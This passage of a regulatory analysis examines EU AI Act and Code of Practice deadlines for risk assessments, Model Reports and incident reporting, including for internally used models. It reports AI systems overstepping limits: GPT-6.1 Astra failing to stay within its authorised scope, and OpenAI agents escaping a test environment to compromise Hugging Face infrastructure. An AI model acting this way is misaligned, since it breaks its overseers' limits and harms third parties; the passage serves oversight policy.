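| Fable 5.1 | New report or update, with a full assessment either way | Whether it is a further-trained Fable 5 |
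| Opus 5.5 | New report, or an update if it is a version of Opus 5 | Its training history |
| Sonnet 5.5 | New report or update, perhaps with lighter duties | Its training history, and which model Anthropic compared it with |

**Fable 5.** Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes the two as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, so they are best understood as two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) has a changelog dated 11 June, which refers to an earlier description of the "initial version" of certain safeguards. This suggests that Anthropic had changed those safeguards within two days of release. The code would not normally have required a report update if Anthropic only made them stricter, because its case for accepting the risks was no weaker. If it loosened them materially, it had to update the report before making the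 change.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card, reports another interruption the next day, 12 June, when access to both models stopped after a US export-control directive. Restoring access would not alone have required a new report, because a company can place a model on the EU market only once. Any changes Anthropic made in the meantime could still have required an update.

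Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it may qualify for the "similarly safe or safer" route for at least some risks. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, but Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Anthropic would have to show that this change does not materially increase the risk. Even if it did, it would still need a Model Report, because the report must justify the comparison.

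Doing nothing is least plausible for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the model advances the frontier in coding and other work and has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. It also calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 configurations of "a new large language model", which favours a new report but does not establish that there was a new pre-training run. Whether Anthropic owed a new report or an update affects when the AI Office sees the result. A new report was due by 1 September, but if Anthropic had confirmed an update that day, it could have delivered it as late as 8 September.

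**Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.** A company is unlikely to give a new number to a release that changes nothing of substance, so "neither" would need a good explanation here as well. Sonnet 5.5 could qualify for lighter duties if it holds a similar place in the range to its predecessor. But being the smaller product is not enough, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models even though it did not advance the company's capability frontier.

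Anthropic released Opus 5.5 15 business days after Fable 5.1, less than the 20 that the chapter suggests for most evaluations. If Anthropic allowed 20 business days to evaluate Opus 5.5, it began before Fable 5.1 was released. A company that releases models this close together has to run assessments in parallel, which increases the risk that staff copy conclusions from one to the next without checking that they still apply.

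An update may also have been due for reasons unrelated to any release. In July Anthropic assessed Opus 5's alignment risk as very low. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, explaining that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its August Risk Report gives the reasons and covers the company's models as of 15 July, which include Fable 5. Anthropic's lower confidence could be a reason to update the reports on both earlier models. Anthropic might answer that the risk is still acceptable, but a justification can become materially weaker even if it still holds.

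Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made such updates, because its system cards and Risk Reports are not the reports it gives the AI Office. Anthropic does confirm that its Frontier Compliance Framework is also its framework for the EU code.

### How much room the wording leaves

The six-month rule probably mattered little here. Fable 5's update would have been due on 9 December, but by then Anthropic had released a more capable successor. If Fable 5 was no longer among the company's "most capable models", the six-month duty no longer applied, even if many customers were still using it.

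That phrase is hard to apply because the plural "models" suggests that more than one can qualify, but not how many. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, but it did better on some evaluations, so it probably belonged to the group. The AI Office should also expect companies to consider each risk separately, because a model that ranks third overall could still be the company's best at hacking. If an older model is outside the group, its report still needs an update when something materially weakens the case that its risks are acceptable, but the company doesn't have to reassess the model on a fixed schedule.

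"Materially" is hard to apply when changes are small and frequent. Suppose a company improves a model every month, and each new version can solve hacking challenges half an hour longer than the last. After six months the length has risen from five hours to eight, though no single month's increase looks large. To notice the total rise, the company must compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, not just with the previous month's. The six-month report update should catch any rise the company misses, provided the model is still among its most capable.

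Precise conditions in the Model Report, such as the fictional developer's limits of 20 hours and 5%, reduce this uncertainty. But they also make it harder to postpone an update, so companies have a reason to write vague conditions instead. The AI Office can object to vague conditions when it reads the first report.

"Reasonable" is easier to justify, because some problems take much longer to deal with than others. A weakness in a filter may take two days to fix and a week to test, while signs that a model behaves differently when people are watching could take months to investigate. A single short deadline would be longer than the filter needs and would still lead to a superficial report on the behaviour. When announcing its intention to sign, Anthropic praised the code as an example of "flexible safety standards" that preserve innovation and allow wider deployment. Flexibility can also help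 safety, because a company can spend the first days fixing the problem instead of writing the report.

Each stage adds time, which is dangerous because customers may be using the model throughout. The company has a reasonable period to complete the update, no fixed limit for its internal approvals and then five business days to deliver it, with 15 more if the AI Office allows the delay. The first period starts only when the company becomes aware of the problem, so a company that monitors poorly gets more time. The company must still restrict or withdraw the model if that is necessary to keep the risks acceptable.

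An outer limit would have helped. It could sensibly match the 30 business days for which companies may hold back an evaluator's findings, with extensions for difficult investigations. In the fictional case, the hold-back period ends on 23 August, four days before the update is due at the AI Office. The evaluator could therefore publish the weakness before the office had received the developer's account of it. The developer could prevent this by sending the office a short notice in July, without waiting for the full assessment.

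## Models used inside the company before release, or never released

Market placement sets the date for the full assessment and the Model Report, but a company's staff often work with a model long before customers do. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release. A model can do harm in that period. Thieves can steal its weights, it can break out of a test while running as an agent, and it can pass on unnoticed flaws to a successor it helps train. Staff may also have a version with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers than the version customers will get.

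Suppose the fictional developer gives 300 of its engineers access to its model on 1 February 2027. On 22 February it cancels the release because the model costs too much to run, but the engineers keep using it.

| Duty under the code | What sets the date | Release on 1 March | Release cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Notification or market placement, whichever gives the earlier deadline | 30 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
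| Lighter-touch evaluations | The company's trigger points | Before and after release | For as long as the company develops or uses the model |
| Full assessment | Market placement | Before 1 March | No fixed date |
| Model Report | Market placement | 1 March | Never due |
| Incident reports | The company learns of its model's involvement | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |

If the company cancels the release, the two most demanding duties no longer have a set date, even though its engineers are still using the same model. The table also assumes that the rules cover a model the company uses only internally, which is disputed.

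### The argument that unreleased models are outside the Act

Article 2(1) of the AI Act, which sets out whom the Act binds, treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface and tools. The Act binds companies that place a system on the EU market or put it into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. A lawyer for the fictional developer could argue that the legislators chose not to cover own use for models, since they did cover it for systems.

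Other provisions also suggest that the Act's obligations begin when a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once their models are on the market. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is on the market or in service.

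The wording of Article 2(1) is good evidence for this view, but Article 2(8) supports it less than it seems to. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers work on a model, such as training and testing it, but not using the model for other work, such as writing billing software. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 2(8) also leaves unclear how much development it exempts. Pistillo notes that the exemption could cover all or only some of the planning, pre-training and post-training that come before a model is ready for use. If it covered all of this work, the Act could require almost nothing of a developer before release. Yet the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52(1) can arise before training starts. The Commission also applies providers' obligations from the large pre-training run onwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025).

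These replies are strongest for a model intended for the EU market, since its developer has to assess it during training and be able to account for that work at release. The replies are weaker for a model that never leaves the company, because the earlier duties cannot lead to a placing on the market.

A company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts a model or system built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A model built for sale does not qualify just because researchers use it first. A model built only for research might qualify, depending on the kind of research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither.

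Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not work on better training methods for the next product. He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. CERN uses its particle collider for scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

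### The argument that internal use can bring a model inside

The more persuasive of Pistillo's arguments for covering internal models relies on recital 97 and has three steps:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. They use it as part of a system, such as a coding agent that can run programs and search the company's files.
2. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
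3. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

On this reasoning, if some of the 300 engineers work in Dublin, the fictional developer would have placed its model on the market on 1 February. It should have completed the full assessment before that day and given the AI Office the Model Report by that day.

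The claim about how staff use models is hard to dispute, but the words "in the Union" still impose a limit. If all the engineers work in California, the company is not obviously using the system in the EU. Pistillo suggests that giving access to staff in an EU office could be enough, but leaves open how the phrase will be interpreted.

Recital 97 is the weakest part of the argument. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2(1) does not mention own use for models. The recital also says that a provider's obligations should not apply when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption in a footnote but does not account for it when he concludes that a model is covered once it is part of any internal system in service.

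Read with its exemption, the recital supports the narrower claim that internal use brings a model under the Act if that use is essential to something the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights. The Commission's guidelines use the same test in their examples of placing a model on the market.

Under this test, the exemption probably applies if the fictional developer's staff use the model to summarise their own meetings, but it does not apply if the personnel department uses the model to reject job applicants in Dublin. Writing code for the company's phone app is harder to classify, because engineers could write the code themselves but may no longer be able to do so fast enough. Research on the next model is harder still, because it may be essential to a product that does not exist yet. This use also worries people most. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be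 Bound by It*, considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves autonomously.

The condition about rights is also a problem because the developer would have to assess the risk to people outside the company to find out whether it is exempt from the duty to assess risk. An agent may affect nobody outside the company if it stays within its task, but it may expose personal data if it breaks into another company's network.

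Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market". The definition covers supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and in the EU's guide to product rules, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context. A company that supplies a model to its own staff might fit that description. He concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The legislators seem unlikely to have used two terms for nearly the same thing.

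His argument about the consequences is stronger. If a company's own use brought AI systems under the Act but never general-purpose models, the Act could cover a simple internal hiring tool and leave out the company's most capable model. That would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk, though courts do not rewrite a law merely because it has odd results.

Public statements have not settled whether the Act applies to models used only inside the company. In October 2026, Arab 48 reported that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the Act's rules cover the lifecycle of models. This fits the Commission's guidelines but leaves open whether a model that nobody outside the company uses has a lifecycle in the legal sense. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That power covers only models to which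 the Act applies.

Andrš advises companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house, and the text justifies that caution. The case for covering a model is good when staff in the EU depend on it to run a service for customers, but poor when a small team outside the EU uses it only to study it.

### What signatories have promised

Companies that signed the code have promised more than the Act clearly requires. The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) refers throughout to developing and using a model as well as to making it available. A company's Framework must take into account models that it is only developing or using. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", which includes the company's own use.

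The chapter's list of risk sources is also relevant to internal use. It includes the ability to automate AI research, and the description of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other models. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

A company that wanted to avoid these promises could cite another part of the glossary, under which the Act's definition of a term prevails wherever there is one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. Applied strictly, this would take most unreleased models out of the chapter. It would also contradict recital (a) and the trigger points, which apply to development before market placement. The strict reading should fail because the chapter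 calls for interpretation in light of its purpose.

Even on the generous reading, the code sets no assessment date for internal use. A company must judge the risks acceptable before its staff use a model, but it need not complete a full assessment by then or tell the AI Office what it decided. The company must describe internal use in the Model Report, so the office receives that description after months of such use, or never if the company cancels the release.

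The office may still learn about an unreleased model indirectly, because a company reporting on a model it releases must describe how it intends to develop that model over the next six months, including through the use of other models. If the fictional developer uses its cancelled model to train a smaller one for sale, the smaller model's report should mention this. But the description need only be high-level and would not include test results for the cancelled model.

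### A preview for vetted partners: Claude Mythos Preview

The Decoder reported that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mondaq presents the restriction as a sign that other companies may comply by delaying public access until they have properly evaluated a model.

A limited preview can count as placing a model on the market, because the Act's definition sets no minimum number of customers. If one partner used the preview in the EU to secure its own products, that was probably enough to meet the definition. Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes would not apply to use by another company.

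The code's wording supports this conclusion. Samwald and colleagues' examples of safeguards include giving access to vetted users and gradually expanding it "based on post-market monitoring". Since that monitoring starts when a model is placed on the market, the drafters seem to have expected staged access to come after placement. The full assessment would then be due before the first vetted partner in the EU got access, rather than before public release.

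An outside evaluator in the EU that only tests a model is better seen as part of the assessment than as a customer. If giving it access counted as placing the model on the market, the company could never complete the external tests that the code requires before placement. A partner that also uses the model to find flaws in software it sells is harder to classify, and the answer might depend on the contract.

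If a partner in the EU was using the preview, Anthropic should have completed its full assessment before that use began and delivered the Model Report by then. That use would also have started post-market monitoring and the first six-month period for updates, and a later general release would not have restarted them.

If every partner used the model outside the EU, Article 55 would probably not yet have required a finished assessment. As a signatory, Anthropic would still have needed to judge the risks acceptable before continuing with development and use.

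It is not public where the partners used the model, when the first partner in the EU got access, or whether the partners' contracts excluded use in the EU. It is also not public whether Anthropic gave the AI Office a Model Report. The Commission had difficulty getting hands-on access to the model, but Anthropic could have delivered a report without giving that access. The Commission could not have compelled access before August 2026.

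### A release that did not happen: GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

If nobody outside OpenAI had access and the model counts as a new one, then on the narrow reading of the Act, work on it was development before market placement, so no full assessment or Model Report was due. On the broad reading, both could have been due as soon as OpenAI's staff in the EU began to use the model for something essential to the company's services, regardless of the cancelled release date.

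Measure 4.2 of the code covers a model's development and use as well as its release. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must keep it off the market if necessary, but it has other duties too. If OpenAI judged the risks of GPT-6.1 Astra unacceptable, it also had to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before training the model further or letting staff work with it. If it judged only a public release unacceptable, it could continue internal use, but it would need a reason why the risk was lower there. For a model that exceeds its authorised scope, that reason would have to be something like strong isolation, since staff may well give a model more access than customers do.

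The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model as part of one lifecycle. If GPT-6.1 Astra is a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra was already on the EU market, then the model counts as already on the market when OpenAI ran the tests. Article 2(8) would not apply, because it covers only the time before a model is placed on the market. The updated report would not be due until OpenAI made the change available, but the test results could require an earlier update if they cast doubt on the safety of the version customers were using.

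Judging the case would therefore require knowing the model's training history, why OpenAI stopped, and who inside the company could still use the model afterwards and where.

### Agents under test: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the incident in August. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes an agent powered by two OpenAI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

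A company could make two arguments that the research model falls outside the Act. The first is that the evaluation was testing before market placement, which Article 2(8) excludes. This is plausible for the test itself, which OpenAI intended to stay inside a closed environment, but less convincing for an attack on another company's live systems, which is not what people normally mean by testing a model. The second is that the model might be exempt under Article 2(6) if it was built only for scientific research. That exemption would probably not apply if OpenAI used the model to improve future products.

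The argument may be unnecessary if the other model was already on the EU market, because Article 55 then required OpenAI to report a serious incident involving it without undue delay, whatever the status of the research model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. An incident caused only by a model that its developer never released would be the hardest case.

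OpenAI's promise under the code is clearer. It covers serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle, so OpenAI had to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its models were involved, rather than within five days of the break-in. According to Herbosch, OpenAI did tell the AI Office, but this does not show whether it thought the law required it to, was keeping its promise under the code, or was just being cautious.

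The code also required OpenAI to take what it learned from the incident into account and, depending on the results, to widen its assessment of the models or carry out a full one. If a released model was similar to the research model, OpenAI also had to consider whether the released model's report needed an update.

The Commission could not yet investigate or impose fines at the time of the break-in, because its enforcement powers began shortly afterward. The facts still needed are when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, when it told the office, whether the second model was on the EU market, and whether staff in the EU had used the research model before the test.

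### An earlier fixed date

In all three cases, a date tied to something earlier than market placement would have made the duties clearer. There are several candidates:

- **The start of training.** A company would report a model before training it, as the code's first draft proposed.
- **First internal use.** METR's template already includes tests at this point, and a common rule could require a report as well.
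- **A new risk tier.** A company could report when a model first reaches a higher tier, whether or not it plans a release.
- **A regular interval.** California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send summaries of those assessments to a state office, by default every three months.

The start of training is easy to identify, but little can be known about the finished model at that point. A regular interval avoids arguments about when internal use begins, though a model could be in use for almost three months before the first summary. First internal use is closest to when the risk changes, because people then begin to rely on the model and give it access to real systems.

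If the rule requires a full assessment at that point, the time it would take is a serious objection. The fictional model finishes post-training on 29 January, so 20 business days of evaluation would keep it from the engineers until 1 March. A company with ten internal versions a year would need 200 business days of testing, nearly a working year for one team. Some companies would probably try to avoid the rule by classifying everyone as a member of the development team. The code's principle of proportionality is also a reason not to apply the same rule to every experiment.

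The AI Office would also have to read the results. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the unit responsible for the office's new powers had 36 people.

Companies would also worry about confidentiality, because a report on an unreleased model could reveal their plans and research methods. The Act's confidentiality rules would cover such a report but would not protect it from hackers. When the Commission discussed access to new models in May 2026, journalists asked how it would keep that access secure, but its spokesperson gave no specifics. But a short report without technical details would be less valuable to a thief than access to the model.

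An unfinished model is the right one to test when assessing the risks of its internal use. If engineers are using a model in January without its final filters, a test of that version examines the model they actually have. The results become misleading when the company reuses them to justify a release in March. They may understate what the model can do after more training, or overstate the danger to customers because the final filters did not exist when the test was run.

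A short report when a model is first used internally would avoid most of the burden. It could contain the same justification as an interim Model Report and the results of a lighter-touch evaluation. The duty to report could apply only when staff outside the development team get a model that has reached a new risk tier or can act on live systems without supervision. The fictional developer would send its report by 1 February and still have until 1 March to complete the full assessment. If it then cancelled the release, the AI Office would at least know that the model existed and why the company thought it was safe to use.

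Signatories could agree to this voluntarily. Making it compulsory for every provider would probably require an amendment to the Act, because the Commission cannot use guidance to extend the Act to models it does not cover.

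## Who signed, what signing commits them to, and how it is checked

Most of the deadlines described so far come from the code, so they apply only to companies that have signed it. The deadline for confirming a Framework, for example, applies only to developers on the European Commission's list of signatories.

### The signatories

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

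Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026, not counting xAI, and 21 by 1 August. AI Studio Delta had joined by then, and eight signatories were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

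The list does not explain the removals. The companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time. The AI Office may also have removed companies that do not develop general-purpose models, since only current and potential providers of such models can sign the code. The removals came shortly before enforcement began on 2 August, so the AI Office may have been correcting the list in time for that, but this is a guess. None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models, so their departure probably did not change who follows the Safety and Security chapter.

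### Signatories the chapter does not affect

For many of the remaining companies, signing the chapter has no practical effect, because its commitments apply only to models with systemic risk. If a signatory's largest model took 5×10^23 FLOP to train, a twentieth of the threshold, the company does not have to confirm a Framework or deliver a Model Report unless the Commission designates that model as having systemic risk.

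In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission makes an exception for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. They can sign the chapter, but the Commission then expects them to name the models to which they will apply its measures. A small developer can therefore follow the procedure voluntarily, for example to reassure customers.

The list of signatories does not show which of them have a model with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under it, so a count of signatures overstates how many companies follow its timetable. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better guide.

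### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta is the most prominent American developer that has not signed. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a French law firm's account of the code, dates Meta's refusal to 18 July 2025, eight days after the code's publication. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued in a public post that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

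The code's flexible wording leaves signatories unsure what the AI Office will accept, but refusing to sign does not remove that uncertainty, since Article 55 is even less specific. The complaint that the code goes too far is stronger, because Article 55 does not mention, for example, independent external evaluators or a board committee that oversees risk. The Commission answers that the code describes one way of meeting existing duties, and that companies may choose another.

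Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta refused to sign, which shows that a large company could say no, although the Commission does make signing attractive.

xAI took a middle course. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help in showing compliance with the duties that chapter covers, so xAI must use other means to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Its partial signature makes no difference to the procedure described here. xAI has made the same promises about Frameworks, assessments and Model Reports as Anthropic or Google.

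Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. The list alone does not show whether they refused to sign or never considered it. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, the Act still applies to them, even if they publish the model under an open licence. The Act's documentation exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab 48 explains.

### What a signature changes

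A senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, signs a form and sends it to the AI Office. There is no deadline. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signing signals a company's intention to adhere to the code. In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company does. Adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act, so UGGC Avocats overstates the benefit when it writes of a "presumption of compliance".

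A provider that has not signed the code must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's. The Commission also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they are complying.

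| Subject | Signatory | Other provider of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission | Within two weeks, under the Act | The same |
| Framework | Four weeks after notification or two weeks before market placement, whichever is earlier | No fixed date |
| Full assessment | Before market placement | Must assess and mitigate risks, with no fixed date |
| Model Report | By market placement, with a short delay possible | No Model Report, but must explain its measures to the AI Office |
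| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Regular report updates | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | No fixed date |

In practice, the difference may be smaller than it looks in the table. If a company that has not signed took 40 days to report a death involving its model, it would find it hard to explain why that was not an undue delay, because the code gives signatories 10 days.

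The Commission cannot fine a provider solely for missing a deadline that appears only in the code. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested. If the fictional developer confirmed its Framework seven weeks late, on 20 January 2027 instead of 30 November 2026, the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to assess or mitigate risks as Article 55 requires. The late Framework would be useful evidence of that, especially if training had continued without a test plan. If the developer notified the Commission seven weeks late, however, it would infringe the Act directly.

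Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This may be why signatories, as Bertuzzi reported, expected smaller fines as well as less scrutiny. But a company that signed and then ignored its commitments would have a weak case for a smaller fine.

The Commission was lenient towards early signatories because the code was new. A company that signs in late 2026 has had more than a year to read it, so that reason would hardly apply.

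The right to withdraw also limits what a signature guarantees. Suppose the fictional developer misses its Framework deadline on 30 November and withdraws the next day. It would no longer be committed to delivering a Model Report by 1 March, but Article 55 would still apply, and the AI Office would want to know how the company planned to comply. Withdrawing would also draw attention to the company just after it missed a deadline. Withdrawal could be more tempting for a company that is on schedule but expects a difficult assessment.

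Changes to the code also need new consent from signatories. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A stricter timetable, such as one requiring a report when staff first use a model internally, would therefore not bind current signatories automatically.

In April 2026, RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported on talks between the EU and Anthropic about the company's models, some of which were not yet available in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the code and was therefore obliged to assess and mitigate risks. His remark does not settle the law, but it suggests that the Commission expects signatories to keep their commitments before a model reaches the EU market.

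### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can discuss what those promises mean in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 30 January 2026 and chairs. Membership is optional, but *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories have joined.

The Taskforce must meet at least once a year, and the AI Office can call further meetings on its own initiative or at members' request. The Taskforce had held four meetings by the end of July 2026. Members exchange views on applying the code, discuss new research and comment on draft guidance, and they may also hear from outsiders. The AI Office still runs its usual public consultations. A public document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

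The Taskforce can make the timetable more consistent. It is well placed to notice if one company counts its six months from release and another from the last update. It could also discuss what "without delay" means for an interim Model Report, so that companies don't have to guess just before a launch.

The AI Office, not the Taskforce, decides whether a particular company met a deadline, and it may know things about one member that it cannot tell the others. In the Taskforce, companies can discuss with the regulator how to interpret the rules they must follow, while most of the public is absent. The AI Office has promised to publish summaries of the meetings, but these are high-level and omit commercially confidential matters. A reader may therefore learn that members discussed a subject, but not which company wanted a looser interpretation.

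### How the AI Office can check the dates

The AI Office already has several of the dates it needs: when a company notified the Commission, gave access to its Framework, delivered its Model Report and reported an incident. It has a harder time establishing what happened inside the company between those dates.

Measure 10.1 of the chapter requires each signatory to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, and to give them to the AI Office on request. The signatory must keep these records for at least 10 years after placing the model on the market, which for the fictional model means until at least 1 March 2037.

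The company must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk assessment and mitigation. If it relies on a particular best practice or a more advanced method, it must be able to justify the choice. It does not have to keep all of this in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but a timeline assembled two years later is weaker evidence than a test log or committee minutes written at the time, so a careful company would keep the originals.

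The AI Office can then compare the company's records with each other and with the dates it already has:

| Question | What to compare | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company confirm its Framework on time? | Notification, minutes of the approval and the Framework's version history | Usually nothing |
| Did it test at its trigger points? | Framework, training logs and test logs | Usually nothing |
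| Did it finish the full assessment before release? | Evaluation results, the decision to proceed and the release date | The release date |
| Did the Model Report arrive on time? | Delivery record and the release date | The release date |
| Did the company update the report before changing the model? | The report's changelog and the product's release notes | The release notes |

Dated versions and changelogs are particularly useful for checking updates. The fictional developer confirmed its updated report on 11 June 2027 and gave customers the browser on 14 June, which is the right order. If the changelog dated the update 16 June, a reader with no technical expertise could see that the browser had been on the market for two days without a completed report.

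Test samples can also show that a test ran too late. Suppose the fictional Model Report is dated 1 March, but the log behind one of its samples shows that the test ran on 8 March. Either the company changed the report after dating it, or one of the dates is wrong. If the test was essential to the release decision and did run after customers got the model, the company released the model before finishing its assessment.

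A company can meet its deadlines and still do poor work. For example, a committee could approve a 200-page report an hour after receiving it. The AI Office should therefore also check how long each step took. If a company records three days of testing for a new and difficult risk, the AI Office has reason to ask why the company didn't need the 20 business days that the chapter suggests.

### What outsiders cannot see

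Journalists and researchers can compare a model's release date with the dates of the company's system card, public framework and any summary it publishes. A gap may give them reason to question the company, but these dates don't show when the AI Office received the confidential Model Report. A system card published on release day shows that the company had written up some of its results by then, but not that it had sent the report. If the card appears three weeks later, the report may still have arrived on time.

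Public frameworks have the same limitation, because the publication date doesn't show when the company confirmed the document. If a rule requires confirmation at least two weeks before a release, a company that publishes a new version only ten days before may still have complied. It may have confirmed the document a month earlier and published it only after removing trade secrets.

Outsiders usually cannot see when a company notified the Commission, what its trigger points were, whether it missed one, or whether the AI Office allowed it to deliver a report late. The list of signatories has no dates of joining or leaving, so outsiders can find the departure of the eight small companies only by comparing old copies. If a larger company left for a few months and then signed again, the current list would not show it.

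Companies can fill some of these gaps themselves. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the code. OpenAI published this description of its own practices two days before enforcement began and about two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The description can help readers understand what OpenAI intends to do, but to show that it kept to the timetable, OpenAI would have to give the dates on which it confirmed its Framework, finished each assessment and delivered each report. It could publish those dates without revealing test questions or trade secrets.

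Developers have to decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions, a gap that dates alone would not fill. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

Her criticism is too broad for signatories, which must record their key decisions and explain in the Model Report why they chose to proceed. But she is right about what the public can see, and a common set of categories would also help the AI Office. For example, one company might stop testing when its scores level off and another when its 20 days are over. Both could call their evaluations "complete", and only a common way of describing the decision would show that they meant different things.

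### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage informally with providers until 2 August 2026. It can now require documents and other information under Article 91, conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. The Commission's strongest powers are to restrict a model's availability or have the company withdraw or recall it.

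The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. A company with turnover of €500 million or less could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, and one with €20 billion could face up to €600 million.

Whether that deters a large company depends on what compliance costs. In the earlier schedule, a second round of evaluation delayed the fictional release by six weeks. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover takes in about €2.3 billion in that time. If the delay cost it a fifth of that, it would lose about €460 million, not far below the maximum fine. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, so a company that considered only fines might take the risk. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is a stronger deterrent,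 because it could cost the company the sales it was trying to protect.

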